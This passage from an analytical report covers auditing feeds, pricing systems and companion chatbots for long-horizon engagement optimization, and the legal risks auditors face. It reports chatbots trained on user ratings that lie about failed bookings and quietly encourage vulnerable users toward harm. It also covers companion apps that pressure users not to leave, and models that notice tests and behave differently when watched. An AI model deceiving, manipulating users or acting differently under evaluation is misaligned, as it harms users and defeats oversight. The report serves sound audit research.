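An Uber spokesperson told the BBC that the company did "not recognise the figures". The trade publication TaxiPoint quotes Uber as replying that its British drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March. Uber calculates its share differently, subtracting discounts for passengers and charges such as tolls. The drivers in the study were volunteers, and some may have signed up because they were unhappy with Uber. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from changes in passenger demand or in the number of drivers.

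American records show a similar gap between fares and pay, though without a comparison before and after a change. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, and drivers received $13.60 of that, plus $2.82 in tips.

The British findings have since become part of a wider dispute. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026 on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The group claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. It also alleges that Uber's pay system breaches privacy laws, according to *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026).

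### An outcome or an objective?

The donated records are good evidence that Uber changed its rule for setting pay. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the pay for a trip from its length, time of day and other details. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023. But one trained on trips from 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay, so the new rule was fairly consistent.

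Inferring what the rule maximizes is much harder. A myopic system that maximized profit on each trip would keep more of a fare when the passenger would pay a lot and the driver would accept little. A system that maximized profit over a year might do the same, as long as drivers didn't quit. Longer waits might come from a decision to recruit more drivers, which belongs to the outer loop, not the pricing system.

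The trips on which Uber lost money look more like planning, because it gave up immediate profit. Uber could have been investing in keeping passengers or drivers. But it may also have misjudged what a trip would cost, or promised a passenger a fare before knowing which driver would accept. The drivers' files aren't enough for a regret calculation, because they don't include the fares and pay offers that Uber considered but didn't use, or how people would have responded to them.

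Uber drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who had been driving before it. A system with a long horizon might pay newcomers well until driving for Uber had become a habit. The newcomers might also have earned more because they chose better hours or accepted different trips. Researchers could use the same kind of records to follow new drivers and check whether pay for similar trips falls the longer they stay. If pay fell with each driver's time at Uber, whatever the calendar date, changes in the market would be unlikely to explain it. Before treating the decline as evidence of a long horizon, researchers would still have to rule out that Uber had learned how little each driver would accept.

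## Chatbots and companion apps: looking for engagement-seeking over many turns

Feeds and pricing programs choose from a list of videos, posts or prices, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time. An outsider testing a chatbot for engagement-seeking must therefore first decide which sentences count as engagement-seeking. Many chatbots also store notes about their users and use them in later conversations. Like Douyin's long viewing histories, these notes are evidence that the system has memory, but they don't show that it plans ahead.

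The natural step for a chatbot is a *turn*, meaning one message from the user and one reply. A discount factor of γ = 0.9 per turn gives a horizon of about ten turns, which may take only ten minutes. The horizon would then cover little more than the current conversation, and the user's return the next day would hardly count.

### How a long-run goal gets into a chatbot

A company first trains a language model to imitate text, then adjusts it using feedback, such as users' ratings. If people give a reply a thumbs-up, training makes similar replies more likely. But people usually rate a reply straight away, so ratings can reward advice that they later regret following.

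The company can also train on conversation length, by labeling a reply good if the user wrote back and bad if the conversation ended there. Return visits are closer to what a subscription business wants, but to measure a version's 30-day retention, the company has to wait 30 days and keep the same users on that version throughout. It can avoid the wait by training on a quick signal that predicts return visits, as Meta did with "Love" reactions.

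Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has published the results of such training. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a language model that wrote four candidate replies to each message. A smaller *reward model* scored the candidates, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The researchers trained three reward models to predict different things and gave each to a separate group of new users for 30 days. A further group had no reward model. Compared with that group, the results were:

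| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of the comparison group were active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

The reward models looked ahead only to the user's next few actions. The 30-day horizon was in the outer loop, where staff compared versions by retention. Chai normally screened new versions by conversation length over about twelve hours, and ran 30-day tests only on those that beat the previous best. The second version in the table would probably have failed that screen because it barely lengthened conversations, even though it raised retention twice as much as the first.

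An outsider who judged these versions by conversation length would also have ranked them wrongly. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly reports that people who had very long sessions with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, had fewer sessions overall. The Zo finding is only a correlation, since different kinds of people may prefer long and short chats, whereas Chai assigned users to its versions.

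The return-visit audit would probably have found nothing at Chai because Chai's system, like Kuaishou's, had no record of what had preceded an account's earlier returns. In the setup that worked best, the reward model received only the last 256 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of a conversation, or roughly 200 words.

### What models learn from a thumbs-up

Chai reported how long people stayed, but not what its chatbots learned to say. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

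In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. After the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

In another scenario, simulated users discussed temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of them gave good ratings for being encouraged to give in. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from hints about their character, and encouraged them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

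An outside audit could easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable in this way, an auditor who draws 50 user profiles at random has a 36% chance of missing them all. The auditor would need about 150 profiles for a 95% chance of including at least one, and would also have to raise the right subject. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is unlikely to help, since Williams and colleagues found that their models reliably justified harmful replies as harmless.

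Their training covered only one or two turns. The two-turn case is the smallest possible example of long-horizon optimization. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and simulated users who try it enjoy it and give better ratings afterward. The chatbot learned to leave the risks out of its first reply to get a better rating later. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behavior. Manipulation therefore needs very little planning, and these experiments don't show whether a company could train a chatbot to plan over weeks.

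### Saying goodbye 1,200 times

A goodbye is a convenient moment to audit because the user has said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps with a form of sock puppet. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people independently judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

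| App | Goodbyes met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the first five apps, and 31.2% if Flourish, a wellness app, is included. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the character tried to stop the user from leaving, for example by grabbing their arm.

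Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it is the one with published evidence of optimizing for retention. It may have changed its system in the two years between its paper and the audit. Even so, we can't use the amount of pressure at goodbye to rank apps by how strongly they optimize for retention.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of such messages on 1,161 people, using a chatbot they had built. After 15 minutes of conversation, each participant said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. People who got the neutral reply stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective tactic, begging the user not to leave, kept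 people for 42 seconds.

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

The experiment didn't test whether anyone came back the next day. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the message was needy or coercive. If people act on that inclination, a system trained on conversation length would learn to use such messages, while one trained on 30-day retention might learn to avoid them.

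### Training, imitation or instruction?

A reward model like Chai's would probably give a high score to "before you go, I want to say one more thing," because people reply to it. But a language model can also learn such lines by imitating people. Chai's engineers trained their model on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland, and characters in novels often beg each other to stay. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn, but that doesn't show what caused it in any particular app.

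The line could also come from an instruction. A company can use hidden text to instruct the chatbot to discourage people from leaving. On Character.AI, users create the characters, so a clingy character may be following its author's description.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that pressure after only four exchanges must be part of an app's default behavior, and that Flourish's result supports their view that an app's purpose matters. Flourish does show that a companion app can avoid this pressure. But it may differ from the other apps in its training, source texts and instructions, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these is responsible.

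Chai's 2023 system allows the clearest separation of these causes because the company published its models and code. Researchers could have the language model write four replies to each of 200 goodbyes, then count how many pressure the user to stay, first among all the replies and then among those the reward model selects. If 10% of all replies applied pressure but 25% of the selected ones did, selection for engagement would explain the increase. The original 10% would probably come from imitation, since the researchers would write the instructions themselves.

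Outsiders testing a closed app could start by creating a character described as never minding when people leave. If the character still pleaded with users to stay, its description wouldn't be the cause, but a hidden company instruction might be.

They could then vary what the pressure achieves, as in the return-visit audit. Whenever the chatbot objected to a goodbye, accounts in one group would send ten more messages and then stay away for two days. If it let them go, they would return the next day. Accounts in the other group would always leave at once and return the next day. The systems should then differ as follows, provided they can learn how each account responds:

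| What drives the chatbot | Pressure on the first group, compared with the second |
|---|---|
| Optimizing conversation length | More |
| Optimizing return visits | Less |
| Imitation or a fixed instruction | About the same |

A chatbot that rereads its old conversations might repeat a line that got a reply before just because it tends to continue patterns in text, and this could look like optimizing for longer conversations. Finding less pressure on the first group would be more informative, because repetition wouldn't explain it. As with the feeds, finding no difference would prove little.

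### Following people for weeks

Studies of real users can measure whether they return. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after that period ended, 14 people said they had kept using the chatbot, and six of them still were. Forty said they had kept playing the word games, and 26 of them still were. So a companion chatbot isn't necessarily more habit-forming than a simple game, at least for people who didn't choose to use it.

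*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who had chosen to use Character.AI. Unlike the TikTok donations, the follow-up survey included 108 people who had quit. Those who used the app most intensively at the start were more likely to be using chatbots later. This could mean that heavy use forms a habit, or that people who like chatbots use them more and for longer.

To find out what a chatbot said before someone returned, researchers need the conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection of ChatGPT histories that 300 people obtained through their European right of access. With records like these, researchers could count how often replies end with an offer to do something more, and check whether people who accept such offers later receive more of them. If the offers became more common for everyone on the same date, the likely cause would be a new version of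 the model. An increase that depended on how each person had responded would suggest personalization, though not necessarily planning.

The audit *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) combines donated conversations with a controlled study. Users donated 553 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, of which 145 remained after the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. The controlled study added 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions and only minimal instructions.

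The donated transcripts omit the settings that users or platforms gave the characters, so they can't show whether a clingy reply followed an instruction. The controlled study avoids this problem because the researchers knew their chatbot's instructions. If that chatbot rarely objected to goodbyes while the commercial ones often did, imitation by a general-purpose model would be a less likely explanation. The difference could still come from either the companion apps' training or their instructions.

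People who donate conversations are also unusual. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that only 767 of 2,884 participants in an earlier study completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated Character.AI conversations with participants who didn't. Long-standing users and people who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely. If 2% of users were vulnerable in the way Williams and colleagues simulated, a random sample of 237 would contain about five of them. The number among these donors could be higher or lower, because unhappy people were overrepresented and heavy users underrepresented.

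### When the model suspects a test

Recent language models often consider whether they are being tested, which a video ranker cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined this in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

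That figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it concluded that it was or changed its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for saying too little about changes in behavior. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of the model, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice, but cheema points out that it didn't estimate how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

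Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can affect similar models very differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, with results that peralice calls very tentative, in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

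We can't apply the 96% to companion apps. It comes from one model in one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. An ordinary chat contains fewer signs of a test, and companion apps may run quite different models. But a capable model might still recognize four bland exchanges followed by a stock goodbye as a test. If chatbots are more restrained when they detect a test, an audit that finds no pressure could be missing what real users experience. The high rates at PolyBuzz and Talkie are harder to dismiss, because test detection could explain them only if it made those chatbots more manipulative.

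Auditors can't solve this by discarding the runs in which a model suspects a test. If it suspected one in 96% of runs, only eight of 200 goodbyes would remain, and the auditors would need to see the model's reasoning to know which eight. They can't just ask the chatbot whether something looks like a test either, because the question can itself suggest that it is one, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains.

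Donated conversations are a useful check on an audit because they weren't tests when they took place. Researchers could replay a donor's conversation from a new account, up to the goodbye, and compare the reply with the one the donor received. If the replies to the replays consistently put less pressure on the user to stay, the audit would probably be underestimating what users experience. The comparison would require the same model version, instructions and stored memories, and outsiders often can't confirm any of these. The company might also recognize research accounts and treat them differently, even if the model didn't detect the test.

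## United States law: computer-crime statutes, contracts and lawsuits

Many of the audits described so far probably broke a platform's terms of service, which typically ban fake accounts and *scraping*, the collection of data from web pages by software. In the United States, a researcher who breaks such terms could in principle face a criminal charge or a lawsuit. The platform can also close the researcher's accounts without going to court. The risks depend on the method:

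| Method | Main legal risk | What the platform can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages without an account | Contract claims, if the terms bind mere visitors; computer-crime claims after a warning letter | Block the scraper |
| Sock puppets | Contract claims over fake accounts | Suspend the puppets and the researchers' own accounts |
| Browser extension for donated data | Contract claims; privacy complaints from people who never agreed to take part | Suspend accounts, or redesign the page so that the extension fails |
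| Histories that users download and donate | Mainly the duty to protect donors' data | Leave useful fields out of the file |
| Another organization's login to a data tool | Computer-crime and contract claims | Cancel the login |

### Are fake accounts a crime?

The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It also lets companies sue over certain losses. For years, courts disagreed about whether someone who breaks a website's rules loses authorization.

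Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, went to court before running a study to settle whether breaking websites' terms for it would be a crime. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job postings to test whether hiring sites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to state in each profile and posting that it wasn't real, but the accounts would still break the sites' terms. In March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that carrying out the plan wouldn't be a crime.

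The government had argued that a homepage notice making access conditional on even one term of service could be enough for criminal liability. The court disagreed, holding that a user is liable only for bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password requirement. Terms of service are often long and subject to change, and treating them as gates would let every website owner define crimes. Wilson and Mislove would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves, so they wouldn't bypass a gate.

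The 2020 opinion in this case covers only criminal liability under one statute. The court warned that breaking a platform's terms "may have consequences for civil liability" under other laws, so a platform can still sue for breach of contract. Some audit papers overstate the ruling. Morosini and colleagues, who ran 1,120 sock puppets on X, write that a 2018 decision "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research purposes," but they link to the 2020 opinion, which is narrower than that.

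The 2018 ruling in the same case was less favorable to researchers. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the court then read the statute as prohibiting fake accounts on job sites and allowed a constitutional challenge to continue. The lawyers call the 2020 ruling a victory but "just one judge's opinion". In that ruling, the court dismissed the case as moot, and other courts don't have to follow its reasoning. Morosini and colleagues also had a law clinic check their plans, which was probably more useful than relying on the ruling.

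The Supreme Court interpreted the statute a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his job. The Court ruled six to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the database was open to him whatever his reason for searching it. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The ruling supports the reasoning in *Sandvig*, but the Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too, which is the most important question for sock puppets.

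*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that defeating a computer-crime claim may not be enough, because a scraper can still be liable for breach of contract. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. After LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter, hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. In these preliminary rulings, it found that the computer-crime statute probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can view without a password. Later in 2022, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

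The *hiQ* rulings offer little protection to someone studying personalized feeds, because most of these feeds require a login. YouTube also works without one, and a logged-out audit is legally safer, but it is less likely to detect long-horizon optimization because the system has no viewing history to use.

The *Sandvig* court didn't decide whether a warning letter can withdraw permission to visit otherwise public pages, because nobody had sent Wilson or Mislove one. It also didn't decide whether researchers may use false or borrowed business details to pass an identity check. A similar question could arise if auditors used someone else's identity document to pass a platform's age check.

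Criminal charges against an academic auditor nevertheless seem unlikely. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors that breaking terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, wasn't enough to justify charges. The policy doesn't bind companies, and the department can change it.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook blocked a research team's access to its platform without suing. In 2020, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed each volunteer, along with Facebook's explanation of why that volunteer had been targeted. The researchers published the political ads in a database called the Ad Observatory. Facebook sent them a letter in October 2020 telling them to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also ended their access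 to Facebook's ad archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

Facebook argued that the volunteers couldn't consent for other people. It said the extension collected usernames, profile links and other details of users who hadn't installed it. The researchers replied that those accounts belonged to advertisers, who had paid to show their messages to the public.

Facebook had good reason to be careful. An academic's quiz app had earlier collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of them only because a friend had installed it. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion and run a stricter privacy program. Giving access to anyone who claimed to be a researcher could allow the same kind of misuse again.

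Facebook also cited its FTC settlement as a reason for disabling the accounts. Two days later, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then, Facebook had acknowledged that the settlement didn't require it to disable the accounts. Levine didn't order the company to restore access, and no court ever ruled on its privacy argument.

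The dispute led researchers to form the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), they did so in 2022, after Meta, Facebook's parent company, told the two NYU researchers to abandon a study. The coalition now has about 500 members in 47 countries.

The privacy problem also affects studies of planning horizons. To learn whether a feed responds to people's return visits, researchers would need an extension that records both the feed and the visits for months. On Facebook, those records could include hundreds of posts by volunteers' friends who never agreed to take part. The extension could reduce the risk by sorting each post into a category on the volunteer's own computer and sending researchers only the category and the time, but the researchers could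 not then check the sorting.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit whose reports had criticized X for allowing hate speech and misinformation. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the CFAA, according to Nayar of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. X objected to CCDH's scraping and to its use of Brandwatch, a commercial tool for analyzing posts. Michigan Public (2024) reports that X accused CCDH of using the tool to get unauthorized access to nonpublic data. X sought damages for the tens of millions of dollars it said it had lost when advertisers left after the reports.

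Judge Charles Breyer doubted that a contract could cover such losses. At a hearing in February 2024, he told X's lawyer that the company could recover lost advertising only if CCDH could have foreseen the loss when it agreed to the terms, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*.

Breyer dismissed the case on March 25, 2024. He relied partly on a California law that lets defendants quickly end lawsuits over what they have said on public issues. MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* quotes his ruling: "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech." He also found that X hadn't described the kind of technical loss that the CFAA covers. The contract claim failed over damages, so the ruling doesn't establish that researchers may scrape X.

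X appealed, arguing that its case was about data security and that CCDH had scraped its data to damage its business, not to report news. MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024) summarizes a later brief, in which X complained that Breyer had turned ordinary contract claims into a defamation claim X had never made.

EFF (2024), a brief supporting CCDH, argues narrowly that a company can't recover damages for harm to its reputation just by alleging that someone broke a ban on scraping. It also argues more broadly that California law makes such a ban unenforceable against scraping that enables speech in the public interest. If the appeals court accepts only the narrow argument, scraping could still be a breach of contract, but a platform couldn't recover damages from researchers for how advertisers reacted to the research.

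The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed skeptical of X's case. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

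Companies can also avoid arguments about damages by setting the amount in advance. In November 2024, X added to its terms a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who viewed more than a million posts in a day. The audit by Morosini and colleagues logged just over 200,000 appearances of posts in 24 days, far below that limit. A clause like this affects bulk scraping much more than a few hundred sock puppets that view posts slowly.

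A researcher protected by California's speech law may still face a lawsuit elsewhere. X has also sued Media Matters, another nonprofit that criticized it, in several courts. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the appeals court lifted an order blocking X's defamation suit in Ireland, because Media Matters had waited too long to request it.

### Closed research tools and proposals to replace them

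Researchers have fewer alternatives to scraping and fake accounts than they used to. X ended academics' free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Neither tool recorded what a particular person's feed contained or whether that person came back the next day, so neither could have revealed a planning horizon. But both provided a useful baseline. If a sock puppet's feed fills up with arguments, researchers need to know whether the ranker has started favoring them or people are posting more of them.

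One proposed remedy is a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects researchers from liability if they follow set conditions, such as removing personal details. Platforms could write one into their terms, or Congress could pass one. Another remedy is mandated access, which would require platforms to give data to approved researchers. Earlier versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill, combined the two. Boutopoulou reports that senators have reintroduced the bill.

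The details of a safe harbor matter a lot for detecting long horizons. One limited to public posts would protect the kind of scraping X objected to, but not sock puppets that log in to record a personalized feed. Mandated access could be much more useful if it included the results of product tests and the labels used in training. Researchers could then see that a model had learned to predict whether users would return within seven days, as at Pinterest, instead of inferring it from the feed. European law already lets approved researchers request nonpublic data.

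An American disclosure law would probably face a constitutional challenge. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law requiring large platforms to report how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other controversial material. The court accepted the state's interest in transparency but found that these parts violated the First Amendment. Requiring a company to disclose the time window of its training reward seems easier to defend, since the window is a technical fact and not an opinion about speech. The company could still object that the window is a trade secret.

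### Visa measures against people who study platforms

Some researchers also face pressure from the government. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. The program lost its funding and leadership and eventually wound down, according to the opinion in the coalition's lawsuit.

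In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreigners whom the government considers complicit in censoring Americans. The government's examples included foreign officials who fine American platforms or threaten people with arrest over their posts. That December, the State Department told consular officers to check whether H-1B visa applicants had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or trust and safety. Technology companies use these visas to hire skilled workers. Later that month, Rubio barred five people from the country. One of them, CCDH head Imran Ahmed, already lived in the United States as a permanent resident and obtained a court order against his detention.

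The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued over the policy in March 2026. Some of its noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and it had paused its in-person events in the United States. On July 14, the court suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that the policy probably violates the First Amendment by penalizing people for their viewpoint. The government had cited its authority over immigration and foreign affairs, but the court replied that the government could still act on grounds unrelated to protected speech.

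The dispute is now over how much the suspension covers. On November 4, the court granted the coalition's request to include a disputed paragraph, according to the docket in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The court had earlier refused to add a broad ban on retaliation against people involved in the lawsuit, calling the remaining risk too speculative.

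A study of a feed's planning horizon isn't obviously work on "censorship", but it uses the same methods as studies of misinformation, and often the same people run both. Horizon studies also last longer, so a foreign doctoral student who plans to run accounts for a year has to consider what might happen at the border in that time.

### Running the same accounts for months

A long study gives a platform more time to notice it. The audit by Morosini and colleagues lasted 24 days. Facebook sent its first letter to the NYU researchers within weeks of the extension's release and disabled their accounts about ten months later. If a letter arrives in the second month of a six-month study, the researchers must either abandon the study or continue after a warning, a situation *Sandvig* left unresolved.

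Longer studies also lose more accounts to suspension. If each account has a 1% chance of suspension per day, 79% of the accounts are still running after 24 days, but only 16% are after 180 days. To finish with 200 accounts, researchers would have to start with about 255 for a 24-day study and 1,220 for a 180-day one, and each extra account is another breach of the terms. Replacing suspended accounts doesn't solve the problem, since new accounts lack the months of history that the study needs.

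Suspensions can also bias the return-visit audit, in which only the dependent accounts' visits depend on being shown item B. Suppose a long-horizon system shows B to half of the dependent accounts on 70% of their visits and to the other half on 50%, for an average of 60%. It shows B to independent accounts on 50% of visits. The dependent accounts that see more B also visit more often, which makes them easier for the platform to detect. If the platform suspends 80% of these accounts but only 20% of the other dependent accounts, the average among the surviving dependent accounts is 54%. Independent accounts' visits are unrelated to B, so their average stays at 50%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four, and a smaller study might miss it.

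Researchers could avoid this bias by using only the days before the first suspension, but that might leave them with a few weeks of data. They could also ask the platform not to suspend their accounts. The platform would then know which accounts to treat differently, and the results would no longer show what ordinary users get.

Platforms can't easily exempt research accounts they don't know about. A sock puppet that logs in for months and never posts can look much like an account a spammer is preparing for later use, and a security team that ignored such accounts would leave real users less safe. Sock puppets also generate false clicks and can waste advertisers' money. Researchers can limit the harm by using as few accounts as possible, not posting or messaging anyone, and choosing a test that fits the suspected horizon. Several trials fit into a day for YouTube's window of 4 to 10 hours,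 so a study might need only weeks. A 60-day window like Spotify's allows only three separate trials per account in six months.

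## European and British law: rights of access and their limits

American law mainly determines the legal risk outsiders take when they collect data without a platform's permission. European law also requires companies to hand some data over. The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, puts their number at about 25. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the data that companies hold about them.

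| Legal route | Who can use it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of main parameters (DSA, Article 27) | Anyone | Important signals, and perhaps the reasons for their importance |
| Risk assessments and audits (34, 35, 37) | Anyone, after publication | Which risks the company considered |
| Public data (40) | Researchers whom the platform approves | What people posted, but not who saw it |
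| Vetted access (40) | Researchers whom a regulator approves | Feeds, internal documents, test results |
| Explanations and inspections (40, 69, 72) | Mainly the European Commission | The objective and horizon themselves |
| Data exports (GDPR, Articles 15 and 20) | Each user | What the system served one account |

### What platforms have to publish

Under Article 27, a platform's terms must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Those reasons could reveal a long horizon, for example if a video platform explained that it weights likes heavily because they predict return visits.

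Companies have been much vaguer than that. TikTok treats main parameters as "broad categories of signals", while Google and X don't define the term, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability*. If a platform names watch time as a main parameter, it might be predicting how long someone will watch the next video, or adding up viewing over several hours, as YouTube's candidate generator does. It might also use past watch time only as an input and maximize something else.

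The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should stop collecting data to profile a user while that feed is on. This could help with the return-visit audit, because researchers could run their dependent and independent accounts on the unprofiled feed as well. If the two groups still received different items, the cause would have to be something other than a response to each account's habits.

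### Risk assessments and audits

The TikTok case concerns the duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess risks each year and reduce them. Under Article 37, the largest services must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance at least once a year. Nineteen companies published the first audits at the end of 2024. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms had defined some of the benchmarks themselves. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company has disclosed its main parameters, as the company defines them, without learning what the ranker maximizes.

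In the second year of DSA audits, 79% of opinions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Those figures come from KPMG, which conducts some of the audits. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on risk assessment and mitigation. X then hired a different auditor, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for the change, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. Meßmer and Degeling had warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) that without clear guidelines platforms could use audits to legitimize their practices.

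The 2026 reports seem to contain little about recommender objectives. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) charts four topics that recur in the filings of 12 services: guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. None concerns what companies train their recommenders to increase. Some companies had not yet published, and others may discuss objectives in passing. Scott and Jahangir also built a public library of the reports, which outsiders could search for words like "retention". The search matches exact words, so it would miss a report that used "returning users".

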